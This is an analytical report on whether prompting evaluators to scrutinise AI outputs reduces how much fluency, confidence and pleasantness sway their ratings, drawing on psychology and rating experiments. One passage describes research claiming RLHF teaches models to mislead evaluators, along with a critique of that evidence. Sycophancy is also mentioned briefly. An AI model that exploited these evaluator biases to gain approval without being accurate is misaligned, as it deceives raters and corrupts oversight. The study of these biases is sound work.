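# Whether critical analysis reduces evaluators' reliance on the fluency and pleasantness of AI outputs

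## The question and how it can be tested

People who evaluate AI output tend to rate it higher when it reads easily, sounds confident or pleases them, even when its content is no better. A common-sense remedy is to make them think harder, for instance by asking them to look for errors or justify a rating before submitting it. Such requests may well lead people to accept fewer bad answers, but whether they also make people care less about how an answer reads is a separate question that is harder to test.

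### Who judges AI outputs

In this report, an *evaluator* is a person who rates, compares, checks or approves an AI system's output. An AI system that does the same job is called an *AI judge*.

Developers use some evaluators' judgments for *preference training*, in which they train a model on human ratings or comparisons of its outputs. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a second model to predict people's evaluations, then adjust the first model until its outputs score well with the second. If the raters overvalue something, training pushes the model towards it.

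Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to measure how much training on human approval leads models to mislead people. They gave people three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a computer program, and compared outputs from before and after training. Approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points across three set-ups, while correctness barely changed. People also passed wrong outputs more often, by about 24 points on the questions and 18 on the programs. However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and concluded that major bugs, which made the training set-up unrealistic and easy to game, may explain much of the result. They corrected one of the experiments and found no support for the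 original claims. They do not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that argument is still reasonable, but the 2024 figures are poor evidence of the incentive's size.

Public leaderboards draw on a much larger crowd. On the website of Arena (called LMArena until January 2026), visitors read answers from two unnamed models side by side and vote for the better one. In *Hello from LMArena* (2025), the company claimed that these votes had already changed how developers train models and which models they release. In *$100M in eight months* (June 2026), its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, reported more than 82 million votes. Both the claim and the count come from the company itself, but voters' habits would be worth studying even if the votes had only a fraction of that influence. A vote records which answer a visitor preferred, but not whether they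 checked either answer.

Evaluators also include professionals who check an AI draft before someone acts on it. In *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, Liao and Sundar (2022) describe a hypothetical app that suggests a diagnosis from a patient's symptoms and sends it to the patient's doctor to verify. The doctor in their example is a medical expert who is moderately familiar with AI and usually cautious about it. A lapse in checking here is more serious than a skewed ranking because the patient may get the wrong treatment.

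### Surface and substance

The *substance* of an output is its facts, reasoning, completeness and fitness for the task. Its *surface* is the features that can change while the substance stays the same, such as fluency, length, formatting, tone and expressed confidence. For example, a model can give the same wrong dosage in fluent or clumsy prose.

An output's surface features affect its rating partly through what the reader feels. *Processing fluency* is the felt ease of taking in information. Clear sentences produce it, and Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* that repetition does too. Fluency therefore depends on the reader's experience as much as on the text. *Pleasantness* is the positive feeling that an output produces, for example through warmth, praise or agreement. Researchers use the term *sycophancy* when an AI system agrees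 with or flatters the user at the expense of accuracy. Ease and pleasure often occur together, but a blunt correction can be easy to read and still unwelcome.

Surface qualities such as fluency and tone are still worth judging. A leaflet that patients cannot follow has failed, however accurate it is, and so has a condolence letter in the wrong tone. Elangovan and colleagues argue that fluency distorts ratings, but they say they do not want to trivialise it. They count fluency and coherence among the usual criteria for generated text, along with relevance and factual correctness.

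Ease of reading becomes a problem when it affects ratings of something else, such as whether a claim is true or an argument is sound. Ordinary rating methods easily allow this. Elangovan and colleagues sampled 19 papers from leading medical journals and found that 9 assessed factual correctness and completeness with Likert scales, on which people mark how far they agree with a statement. These marks record impressions, so a smooth answer can get a high accuracy rating even if nobody has checked the facts. Overall preference has a similar weakness, since a user may love the email drafts a model writes and still spend as long on email as before.

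Polish can be a sensible clue to whether an answer is right, since careless writing often goes with careless thinking. Liao and Sundar consider a cue to trustworthiness warranted if the system's makers use it truthfully, if it bears on the system's real qualities, and if it leads people to well-calibrated judgments. They also accept that people cannot examine everything and that some rules of thumb are well founded. Whether "well written, so probably right" is one of them depends on the outputs being judged. It may work tolerably for student essays, but it works badly for a model that writes fluently whether or not its claims are correct. The right weight for polish in a judgment of truth therefore depends on how closely the two are actually connected, and it is zero when an experimenter has deliberately removed the connection.

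### Three things to vary

A *scrutiny prompt* is any instruction, question or required step meant to make an evaluator examine an output critically. It can be as simple as a sentence asking the evaluator to look for errors. A more demanding version is the *cognitive forcing function*, a step built into the interface that the evaluator must complete before continuing.

Observing evaluators at work will not settle whether prompts for critical analysis reduce the influence of surface features. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes evaluators who sometimes rewarded fluency, length and apparent completeness, and whose satisfaction rose with the number of references even when the quality was questionable. That is a good reason to suspect a bias. But long, fluent, well-referenced answers may also be better on average, and we cannot tell from observation alone how much lower the same content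 would have scored if presented more plainly.

An experiment can test whether critical analysis reduces evaluators' reliance on fluency and pleasantness if it varies the AI output's style, its accuracy and the evaluators' scrutiny independently. The experimenter takes an accurate output, makes a flawed version of it, and writes each in a polished and a plain style. The experimenter then randomly assigns evaluators to work with or without a prompt to analyze the output critically, which gives eight conditions. Few known studies vary both the style of AI outputs and the scrutiny that people apply to them. Experiments on scrutiny prompts have more often counted the errors that evaluators accepted.

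Changing an answer's style without changing its substance takes some work. Shortening an answer can remove a necessary qualification. Changing how confident it sounds is more of a problem, because "this will cure it" and "this may cure it" are different claims, and if the evidence supports only the weaker one, the confident version is also less accurate. The experimenter therefore needs to fact-check each pair and separately check that the styles really differ. The style check could follow the method in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), which instructs an AI judge to compare two responses for fluency alone, without penalising false or implausible claims or a casual register, and to declare a tie if the two have comparable problems.

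The result of such an experiment fits in one line:

rating = a + b·substance + c·surface + d·(surface × scrutiny) + e·scrutiny + f·(substance × scrutiny)

Substance is 1 for an accurate output and 0 for a flawed one, surface is 1 for polished and 0 for plain, and scrutiny is 1 with the prompt and 0 without it. Without the prompt, accuracy adds b to a rating and polish adds c. The coefficient e is the general change in severity, meaning the marks every output gains or loses when the prompt is present. The coefficient f shows whether the prompt makes accuracy count for more.

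The claim that critical analysis reduces reliance on fluency is about d. With the prompt in place, polish adds c + d. If polish helps an output without the prompt (c is positive), the claim predicts a negative d that brings the sum closer to zero. If d is negative enough to push the sum below zero, evaluators will mark polished work down for being polished. A negative e or a positive f may be welcome, but neither is evidence for the claim.

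### An invented example

Suppose evaluators either accept or reject each output, so the rating is the percentage they accept. The figures below are invented, and the averages assume equal numbers of polished and plain outputs.

| | No prompt | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, polished | 90% | 80% | 85% |
| Accurate, plain | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Flawed, polished | 60% | 50% | 35% |
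| Flawed, plain | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Average acceptance, accurate | 82.5% | 72.5% | 82.5% |
| Average acceptance, flawed | 50% | 40% | 32.5% |
| Average effect of polish | 17.5 points | 17.5 points | 5 points |

Prompt A lowers acceptance of all outputs by 10 percentage points. Evaluators now accept 40% of flawed outputs instead of 50%, so the prompt looks successful if one counts only those errors. But polish still raises acceptance by 15 points for accurate outputs and 20 points for flawed ones, as it did before. In the formula, e is −10, and d and f are both zero.

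Prompt B cuts the effect of polish to 5 points for both accurate and flawed outputs, so d is −12.5. The average effect of accuracy rises from 32.5 points to 50, so f is 17.5. Acceptance of the accurate but plain output rises from 75% to 80%, as one would expect if evaluators had stopped penalizing its plainness, whereas general suspicion would have lowered it.

### Discrimination and the acceptance threshold

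*Overreliance* means accepting an AI output that is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting one that is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) treats reliance as appropriate only when people avoid both by telling correct advice from incorrect. By that standard, Prompt A's effect is mixed. It reduced overreliance but increased under-reliance, raising the share of accurate outputs that evaluators reject from 17.5% to 27.5%.

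Signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people or machines pick out a signal from noise, separates two main quantities. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines them as detection sensitivity, the ability to distinguish signal from noise, and the response criterion, the cut-off at which the detector decides to report a signal. For an evaluator of AI outputs, sensitivity is *discrimination*, how well the person tells good outputs from bad, and the criterion is the *acceptance threshold*, how readily the person accepts any output, good or bad. Psychologists have used the same separation to study how fluency affects people's belief in misinformation.

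The standard index of sensitivity is the distance, in standard deviations, between the two acceptance rates after each is converted to a position on a normal curve. For the invented evaluators, it is about 0.93 with no prompt, 0.85 with Prompt A and 1.39 with Prompt B. Prompt A made them stricter and, if anything, slightly less discerning.

Strictness can be useful, depending on the quality of the outputs being judged. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models people who take advice from an AI system and finds that a neutral threshold works best when person and system are about equally accurate, while a readiness to accept helps when the system is more accurate. In the invented figures, when 900 of 1,000 outputs are accurate, Prompt A stops 10 more flawed outputs but also rejects 90 more good ones. That may still be worthwhile if a single flawed output could kill someone, but this is a decision about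 which errors matter more, and the evaluators have become no better at judging. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) argues for the same distinction formally. It defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation and separately measures what the person loses by failing to tell the situations apart.

Evaluators can also get better at telling good outputs from bad without relying less on fluency. If a hypothetical Prompt C gave them a good reference book, acceptance rates might be 95%, 80%, 40% and 20%, in the order of the table. Evaluators would accept 30% of flawed outputs on average, fewer than under Prompt B, and would separate good from bad more sharply. But polish would still raise acceptance by 15 points for good outputs and 20 points for flawed ones, as it did at the start. A hospital might sensibly prefer Prompt C to Prompt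 B, but a developer collecting ratings for preference training might not, because a model would still gain a good deal under Prompt C by writing more smoothly.

A shrinking gap can also mislead when acceptance falls so low that there is little room for a gap. If a severe prompt leads evaluators to accept 10% of the flawed, polished outputs and 5% of the flawed, plain ones, the gap is 5 points, the same as under Prompt B. But the odds of acceptance (acceptances divided by rejections) are about 2.1 times as high for the polished version, close to the 2.25 times with no prompt. Under Prompt B the ratio is about 1.26. An analyst who finds a negative d in percentage points should therefore check whether the gap also shrinks when measured in odds.

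Evaluators who accept an error were not always persuaded by the output. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance when a person's first decision already matches the AI's advice. An evaluator who held the wrong belief beforehand would have approved the error however it was written. Experimenters can address this by asking evaluators for their own answer first and counting how often they change it after seeing the output. But answering first may itself make people think critically, so the group without the scrutiny prompt has to do it too. The difference between the groups may then understate the prompt's effect on evaluators who normally just read and click.

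## How ease and pleasantness become evidence of quality

Finding an answer easy to follow doesn't tell a reader whether it is right. According to *feelings-as-information* theory, people still treat ease as a sign of correctness because they use their feelings as evidence about whatever they are judging. *Feelings-as-Information Theory* (Schwarz, 2010) applies this idea to moods, emotions, bodily sensations and the felt ease or difficulty of thinking. The part of the theory that deals with moods and emotions is called *affect-as-information*.

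According to the theory, an evaluator reading an AI answer feels something, such as ease or mild pleasure. They attribute the feeling to the answer and treat it as relevant to what they are judging, such as the answer's accuracy. They then rate the answer higher. To make evaluators rely less on fluency, a scrutiny prompt must interrupt at least one of these steps.

In *Feelings and Phenomenal Experiences*, Schwarz and Clore (2007) argue that people automatically treat their feelings as being about whatever has their attention, and that they must consciously think about a feeling's cause to discredit it. They also think people are more likely to rely on asking themselves "How do I feel about it?" when a question is complex and demanding. Whether a long AI-written report is accurate is that kind of question.

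### Moods and their causes

The founding experiments are in Schwarz and Clore's *Mood, Misattribution, and Judgments of Well-Being* (1983). In the first, participants vividly recalled and described a happy or a sad event, and then rated their satisfaction with life on a scale on which 11 meant very satisfied. They did this in an odd little room that researchers had once used for hearing experiments with monkeys. The experimenters told some participants that the room might make them feel tense, told others that it might make them feel elated, and gave the rest no such expectation. A comparison group did not recall an event at all. Schwarz reports these average ratings:

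| Event recalled | Expected the room to make them tense | No expectation | Expected the room to elate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 9.6 | 8.6 | 9.7 |
| Sad | 8.6 | 5.7 | 4.4 |
| None | – | 8.9 | – |

Recalling a sad event lowered life satisfaction to 5.7, against 8.9 in the comparison group, when participants were told nothing about the room affecting their mood. Participants who described the same kind of event but could blame the room for their mood gave 8.6, so the sad mood had almost no effect on their ratings. Schwarz concludes that the feeling had lowered the ratings, since the memories alone should have lowered them whatever people believed about the room.

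Participants who felt sad in a supposedly elating room gave the lowest ratings. Schwarz's explanation is that a feeling seems especially informative when it persists despite something that should have cancelled it. That is plausible, but the difference between 4.4 and 5.7 was not statistically significant.

In the second experiment, interviewers telephoned people on sunny and rainy days, and people reported more satisfaction with life on sunny days. But when the interviewer pretended to be calling from out of town and began by asking about the weather, people no longer reported less satisfaction on rainy days. Although this is the best-known demonstration of the theory, other evidence for it is probably stronger. In *Does Life Seem Better on a Sunny Day?*, Lucas and Lawless (2013) found no reliable effect of the day's weather on life satisfaction among more than a million Americans.

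These results are also hard to apply to AI outputs because, in both experiments, pointing out a cause changed the influence of bad moods only, whereas the worry about AI outputs is that they make people feel good. Schwarz suggests that happy people are less inclined to analyse where their mood came from. Another possible explanation, in the room experiment, is that the happy mood had not raised ratings in the first place. With no story about the room, people who had recalled a happy event gave an average rating of 8.6, slightly below the comparison group. On either explanation, the 1983 experiments do not show that people discount a pleasant feeling once they know its cause, though research on fluency has come closer to showing this.

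### Why easy statements seem true

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed people statements such as "Osorno is a city in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. Antes, Schwan and Huff (2025), in *Processing of veracity cues*, summarise that people judged the hard-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and judged the easy-to-read ones true more often than that, whether or not they were true.

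One explanation is familiarity. Schwarz says that people assume, usually correctly, that familiar material is easier to take in. So when something is easy to take in, they infer that they have met it before, and a claim that seems familiar sounds like one that other people believe. Familiarity can suggest safety as well as truth. In a 2009 experiment, Song and Schwarz gave people the names of supposed food additives, and people thought the additives with hard-to-pronounce names, such as Fluthractnip, were more hazardous than those with easy names, such as Magnalroxate.

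The other explanation is that ease is mildly pleasant and people use the pleasure as evidence. Winkielman and Cacioppo, in *Mind at Ease Puts a Smile on the Face* (2001), detected this pleasure with physiological measures. Stump, Rummel and Voss (2021), in *Is it all about the feeling?*, describe a later experiment by Topolinski and colleagues, who recorded facial muscle activity while people read groups of three words. When the words belonged together, and so were easier to process, the smiling muscle became more active and the frowning muscle relaxed. These small reactions show that fluent material can be slightly pleasant, but not that the pleasure changes what people believe.

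People tend to believe repeated statements more, and most researchers think this is because repetition makes them easier to process. Stump and colleagues tested whether a good feeling from that ease contributes to the effect. In their study, 75 students in Heidelberg sorted statements by topic, and later judged whether a mixture of these and new statements were true. Before the truth judgments, the experimenters told one group that faces would flash on the screen too briefly to see and might affect their feelings. In fact, the screen only flickered slightly. In the control group, the odds that a student called a statement true were 2.4 times as high if it was repeated. In the group that could attribute any passing good feeling to the faces, the study's estimates imply a ratio of about 1.7.

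Giving people another explanation for a pleasant feeling weakened the feeling's apparent influence but did not remove it. Some of the remaining effect may have come from remembering the statements. Other results are mixed. In an earlier experiment by the same team, flashing sad faces before the judgment reduced the effect of repetition after a week but not after ten minutes, and flashing happy faces made no general difference. Stump and colleagues also cite work by Unkelbach and colleagues in which a statement's positivity affected how true it seemed but did not alter the effect of repetition. Pleasure probably explains part of why fluent claims seem true, but nobody has established how much.

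### More belief or worse judgment

In Reber and Schwarz's experiment, people were more likely to believe statements that were easy to read, whether true or false. In signal detection terms, this looks like a lower threshold for accepting easy statements, not a change in discrimination between true and false ones. *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* points out that fluency can affect either one, and that researchers who score only the proportion of correct answers may mistake one effect for the other. If half the statements are false and ease makes people ten percentage points more likely to accept each one, they gain as many correct answers on the true statements as they lose on the false ones, so their overall score doesn't change.

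Fort and Shulman (2024), in *Using a signal detection approach to understand the impacts of processing fluency*, separated the two measures in an online experiment on misinformation with 1,019 people. Participants first did an easy or a difficult task. Some read an article about technology regulation written in plain or complicated words, and others listed two or eight leaders of technology companies. Everyone then judged the same 20 statements, 12 of which were false.

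People rated the easy tasks as easier, with an average of 4.85 on a seven-point scale against 3.71 for the difficult ones. But they told true statements from false about equally well afterwards, with discrimination of 0.98 standard deviations after an easy task and 0.99 after a difficult one. Their overall tendency to answer "true" hardly differed either.

Fort and Shulman nevertheless conclude that ease can make people more discerning by giving them confidence. Participants who found the task easier reported more confidence in their understanding of current events, and more confident participants discriminated slightly better. The estimated gain through confidence was only 0.01 standard deviations for the reading task and 0.02 for the listening task. Fort and Shulman also measured confidence after the statements, and they acknowledge that doing well on the statements may have made people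 confident. Because discrimination was almost identical in the two groups, the evidence for a benefit is weak.

The experiment is less relevant to AI outputs than its subject suggests, because the ease came from an earlier task, not from the statements people judged. It is evidence that ease on one task does not make people generally more willing to believe what comes next. When an evaluator reads a fluent AI answer, the ease comes from the claim being judged, as it did in Reber and Schwarz's study.

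### One impression, several ratings

Evaluators often rate an output on several scales, such as accuracy, completeness and clarity. A pleasant tone might raise several of these scores through the *halo effect*, the influence of an overall impression on ratings of separate attributes. In the classic experiment, reported in Nisbett and Wilson's *The Halo Effect* (1977), students watched one of two filmed interviews with a college instructor who spoke English with a European accent. He was warm in one and cold in the other. Students who saw the warm interview mostly found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold one mostly found them irritating. His mannerisms may have differed between the two performances, but he was the same man with the same accent.

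The students were unaware of this effect and denied that their liking for the instructor had affected their ratings of his features. Those who had seen the cold interview said instead that his irritating features had made them like him less.

An evaluator of AI outputs could make the same mistake in good faith, giving an answer a high mark for accuracy because they liked it, then reporting that they liked it because it was accurate. Evaluators' own accounts of what swayed them are therefore weak evidence, even when they are asked directly about style. Because raters don't notice this halo effect, researchers have also tried warning them about it beforehand.

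The effect of a good feeling on a rating depends, however, on how the evaluator thinks a good output should make them feel, so a good feeling can also lower the rating. Schwarz describes an experiment by Martin and colleagues in which happy and sad people listed birds. When asked to consider whether they were satisfied with what they had done, happy people concluded that they were and stopped, while sad people kept going. When the question was whether they were enjoying the task, the pattern reversed. In another experiment, happy readers rated a sad story lower than sad readers did, apparently because it had failed to make them sad. Similarly, someone who expects tax advice to be sober could give a breezy reply about a tax penalty a lower rating.

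### What makes people trust a feeling

Greifeneder, Bless and Pham (2011), in *When do people rely on affective and cognitive feelings in judgment?*, reviewed the conditions that affect how much people rely on feelings. They covered subtle moods and emotions, along with the ease of bringing things to mind, and found that much the same conditions mattered for both. They did not cover ease of reading, but extending their list to fluent text is natural because Schwarz explains ease of reading and ease of recall in the same way. They identified four conditions besides how intensively people think.

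*Salience* is how noticeable the feeling is. People may not notice a steady level of ease, but a sudden change stands out. Stump and colleagues cite an experiment by Dechêne and colleagues in which fluent statements seemed truer only when people saw them mixed with less fluent ones. If that holds for longer texts, an answer may benefit more from its polish when it appears beside a clumsy one, as it can on Arena, than when every answer is polished.

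*Representativeness* is how much the feeling seems to be a reaction to the thing being judged. The story about the room reduced it, because participants stopped treating their sadness as a reaction to their lives. Such an explanation does not have to be true. The room had not made anyone sad, and the invisible faces in Stump and colleagues' experiment did not exist, but both explanations gave people a reason to disregard what they felt.

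Someone may also accept that a feeling is a reaction to the object but doubt its *relevance* to the question. Schwarz cites a 1998 study by Pham in which feelings influenced people more when they judged how enjoyable an activity would be than when they judged its value for academic achievement. Similarly, ease is much more relevant to an output's readability than to its accuracy. An evaluator asked to rate "overall quality" has to decide how relevant ease is.

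The *malleability* of a judgment is how much feelings can change it. Elegant prose will probably not change the mind of an evaluator who can see that a sum is wrong, but an evaluator who has no idea whether a legal precedent exists has little besides the prose to judge by. Unkelbach and Stahl found that people are especially likely to rely on fluency when they are uncertain whether a statement is true, and Stump and colleagues chose difficult statements for that reason. Schwarz reports that people with expertise in a subject rely less on their feelings when they judge it. By this reasoning, polish should have the most influence on evaluators who are least able to check the content.

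Salience and representativeness also explain why drawing attention to a feeling can strengthen its influence, while drawing attention to its cause can weaken it. In a national survey soon after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Lerner and colleagues had some Americans focus on their fear and others on their anger. Focusing on fear raised people's estimates of risk and their plans for precautions, and focusing on anger lowered both. The survey gave neither group a reason to think that the feeling came from anything but the attacks. The participants in Schwarz and Clore's room did have another explanation for their sadness, and it no longer influenced their judgments.

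Asking an evaluator "how did this answer make you feel?" just before asking for a score may increase the feeling's influence on the score, while a remark about where the feeling came from may reduce it. In practice, it is hard to do one without the other. Keltner, Locke and Audrain found that having people label their feelings with specific emotion words stopped those feelings from influencing unrelated judgments, as effectively as suggesting another cause did. Schwarz thinks the labels led people to work out what the emotion was about. But an evaluator who wonders why they feel pleased after reading a smooth, friendly answer will usually conclude, correctly, that the answer pleased them.

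### When the feeling does come from the text

*Integral* feelings come from the thing a person is judging, and *incidental* feelings come from something else, such as the weather. Most of the evidence for the theory concerns incidental feelings, because experimenters can change them without changing the object. The ease of reading an AI output is integral, so it would be false to tell evaluators that the feeling comes from elsewhere. They need to see that a real reaction to the text is weak evidence that its claims are true. In the review's terms, the feeling is representative of the text but has little relevance to its accuracy.

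Schwarz treats the ease produced by a clear typeface as incidental, even though the typeface is on the page, because it has nothing to do with what the words claim. He reports that the effect of ease disappeared when Novemsky and colleagues drew people's attention to the typeface. If an AI model writes equally smoothly whether it is right or wrong, its smoothness, like a clear typeface, is no evidence that its claims are true. An evaluator who was told this might discount the smoothness too.

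Discounting the ease of clear writing is likely to be harder than discounting a typeface, though. Evaluators can ignore a typeface altogether, but they may have to score clarity as a merit. They would then have to use the feeling of ease to judge readability and disregard it to judge accuracy, and Nisbett and Wilson's students did not manage to keep their impressions apart in that way. Evaluators also need something else to base their judgment on. Schwarz points out that the participants who blamed the room could still give a sensible rating because they knew a great deal about their own lives. Someone who knows no pharmacology may have no other way to judge an answer about drug interactions once they set aside how smoothly it reads.

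It is also hard to show that a feeling influenced a judgment. Slovic and colleagues proposed a separate "affect heuristic" to explain the influence of integral feelings. Schwarz objects that these feelings always occur together with the features that cause them, so an observer cannot tell which of the two influenced the judgment. The same problem arises with AI outputs. One evaluator may rate a polished answer higher because it felt good to read, and another because they reasoned that careful writers tend to be careful thinkers. The effect of polish in a rating experiment includes both. They may need different remedies, since pointing out the cause of a feeling will not help the second evaluator, who needs to learn that polished writing is weak evidence of careful thinking when the writer is an AI.

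### How much a smooth answer should count

Greifeneder and colleagues conclude that using feelings as evidence is usually a sensible strategy, not a constant source of error. Schwarz and Clore say much the same of feelings that the object itself produces. How well fluency indicates truth depends heavily on the answers being judged, as a small calculation with invented numbers shows.

Suppose an evaluator receives 1,000 answers, half of them correct, and cannot check any of them. If 80% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones read fluently, there are 400 fluent correct answers and 200 fluent wrong ones. A fluent answer then has a 67% chance of being correct (400 out of 600), so the evaluator is right to raise their estimate from 50% when an answer reads fluently.

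In another collection, from a model that nearly always writes well, 98% of the correct answers and 95% of the wrong ones are fluent. That makes 490 fluent correct answers and 475 fluent wrong ones, so a fluent answer has about a 51% chance of being correct, and fluency is almost no help in judging correctness. An evaluator who still relied on what they learned from the first collection would be 67% confident that a fluent answer was correct.

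How strongly polish suggests that an answer is right depends on the ratio between the two rates, which is 2 in the first collection and about 1.03 in the second. The ratio would fall below 1 if wrong answers read better than right ones, as might happen if accurate answers needed more awkward qualifications. Polish would then be a reason to doubt an answer slightly more.

Clumsy writing is still informative in the second collection. Only 35 of the 1,000 answers are clumsily written, and 10 of those are correct. A clumsy answer therefore has a 29% chance of being correct, close to the 25% in the first collection. It is reasonable for an evaluator to distrust bad writing, but with so few clumsy answers, this will seldom help.

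The same reasoning applies to agreement. When an independent adviser reaches the same conclusion as a well-informed person, the match is some evidence that both are right. Agreement from a model that would have agreed with whatever the person said may feel just as good, but it provides no evidence that the person is right.

Experience can change how people interpret fluency. Antes and colleagues describe experiments in which Unkelbach first confirmed that people more often judge easily legible statements true. He then added a learning phase in which the easily legible statements tended to be false, and people's answers reversed. The link between ease and truth is therefore at least partly learned, and people can learn to associate ease with falsehood instead. Evaluators who rate AI answers but are never told which fluent ones were wrong have no comparable way to learn this.

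## How much polish, confidence and agreeableness change ratings of AI outputs

Psychology gives good reason to expect that people rate polished AI outputs higher than their content deserves, but only experiments on AI outputs can measure how much higher. Experiments on grammar and confidence have come closest to changing style alone. Length and agreement are harder to isolate, because a longer answer usually contains more information and an agreeable answer usually makes different claims.

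### Fluent prose

In one of the earliest experiments, Wu and Aji (*Style Over Substance*, 2023) asked people to compare AI answers with different planted faults. GPT-4 wrote 12 versions of the answer to each of 40 general questions. Some contained factual errors. Others were correct but imitated an advanced English learner's spelling mistakes or an intermediate learner's grammatical mistakes. Each kind of answer came in a version of about 100 words and one of about 50. Wu and Aji checked the answers by hand and edited any in which GPT-4 hadn't followed its instructions.

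Then 377 crowdworkers compared the answers in pairs, choosing the better one or declaring a tie. Twenty experts, all with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged a sample of 200 pairs. Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64%, counting a tie as half a win. The table shows how many points each fault took off the rating, compared with a correct, well-written answer of about 100 words.

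| Fault | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| One minor factual error | 17 | 25 |
| Several minor factual errors | 59 | 138 |
| Several major factual errors | 66 | 270 |
| Spelling mistakes | 50 | 24 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 76 | 54 |
| Half the length | 121 | 133 |

Crowdworkers penalised bad grammar about as much as major factual errors, while experts penalised the factual errors five times as heavily. The major errors were obvious. One answer recommended dealing with stress by drinking ten cups of coffee a day and practising "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

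The effect of grammar alone was moderate. A 76-point lead means a well-written correct answer would score about 61% against one with grammatical mistakes, and the experts' 54 points correspond to about 58%. These figures may partly reflect differences in substance, since GPT-4 wrote each version afresh instead of adding mistakes to a finished text. In the stress example, the two versions give similar but not identical advice.

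The crowdworkers' choices were also noisy. They agreed with the experts barely more often than chance, and they could submit a choice after 20 seconds, which is less time than most people need to read two 100-word answers. Careless choices would shrink all the gaps in the crowdworkers' column, but would not by themselves make grammar count for as much as dangerous advice. The experts' figures are also uncertain, because some versions appeared in only about 28 of their comparisons.

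Current models rarely make grammatical mistakes, so an evaluator is more likely to compare two fluent answers than a fluent one with a clumsy one. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to this in *LLM or Human?*, using the abstracts of machine-learning papers. Their 69 readers, most of whom had or were working towards a doctorate, used a scale from −2 to +2 to rate an original abstract, a version that a language model had edited, and a version that the model had written from the rest of the paper.

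Among readers who did not know how each abstract had been written, the estimated clarity ratings were 0.82 for the edited abstracts, 0.81 for the AI-written ones and 0.63 for the originals. Readers who did know gave 1.38, 1.04 and 0.98 respectively, but the differences were not statistically significant. Readers who did not know showed no sign of finding the research more trustworthy after editing, with estimates of 0.28 for the edited abstracts and 0.38 for the originals. Readers strongly preferred the edited versions only when they knew how each had been written, so their views about the proper use of AI may explain the preference better than the prose does. The originals were also competent academic writing, so the model had less to improve.

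Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, tested whether people can tell fluent fabrications from fluent true text. They wrote short summaries about silk, matcha and quantum computing, some accurate and others containing inventions such as a "Hua Dynasty" in ancient China. The 81 participants, who had no expertise in the subjects, rated how factual each text was from 0 to 10, sometimes with a label or other signal beside it. Without any signal, they gave the fabrications an average of 6.28 and the true text 5.78, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = .43).

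Zhang and colleagues call this a "fluency trap", but they did not vary fluency. All the texts were well written, and laypeople might have missed an invented dynasty just as often in clumsy prose. One participant did report judging accuracy by "how the text was worded and flowed", but people are often wrong about what influenced their judgments.

The comparison is also imprecise. The p-value implies a margin of roughly 1.2 points either way, so people may have had some ability to tell true from false, or may have believed the fabrications noticeably more than the true text. The topics differed too, since the true text shown without a signal was always about quantum computing, while the false texts were about silk or matcha. The experiment is good evidence that fabrications can seem believable to people who cannot check them, but it does not estimate how much polish adds to their believability.

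### Confidence

The best evidence about confidence comes from *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023). The researchers had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and explain how to do things. They varied the tone with hidden instructions to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", to be cautious and uncertain as if the model did not know the topic, or to use complex or simple language. One group of crowdworkers marked the errors in the resulting 1,500 outputs, a second rated overall quality, and a third rated how assertive and complex the outputs seemed.

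The instructions changed the content of the outputs as well as their tone. Under the cautious instruction, refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%, and some of the remaining outputs were less helpful. For example, when asked how to make sloe gin, one cautious model produced a disclaimer about its limited knowledge and a description of how to make ordinary gin. A lower quality rating for such an answer is not evidence of bias.

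Hosking and colleagues therefore left refusals out of their analysis of errors. They also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate how many errors the outputs contained. Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and missed more in assertive outputs than in cautious ones. By the researchers' count, cautious outputs contained fewer factual errors than ordinary ones, probably because they were shorter and made fewer claims. Yet the cautious tone led crowdworkers to report more factual errors in them than in ordinary outputs.

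This finding is more useful than evidence that evaluators simply prefer confident answers, because tone should not affect the judgment they were making. However, it depends on the researchers' own annotations, which they acknowledge are not strictly unbiased. The results for complex language were different, as crowdworkers reported about the same rate of factual errors in complex and simple outputs, although the researchers found fewer in the complex ones. If anything, evaluators underestimated the accuracy of complex outputs.

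Across all the outputs, overall quality correlated strongly with perceived assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53), but Hosking and colleagues point out that they cannot tell what causes these correlations. Evaluators may like assertive answers, or they may perceive good answers as more assertive. A model may also be more assertive when it has something useful to offer.

Confident wording can help evaluators if it matches how likely the model is to be right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers when they read the models' default explanations. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the models' internal confidence, people's confidence became more realistic and they got better at telling right answers from wrong. The problem is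 that models often sound assured regardless of how sure they have reason to be. Removing all signs of confidence would also remove a potentially informative cue.

### Length

In Wu and Aji's experiment, halving an answer's length lowered crowdworkers' ratings more than any other single fault did. Crowdworkers rated 100-word answers with several major factual errors at 1025 and correct 50-word answers at 970. Experts strongly preferred the short, correct answers, rating them at 1029 and the long, wrong ones at 892.

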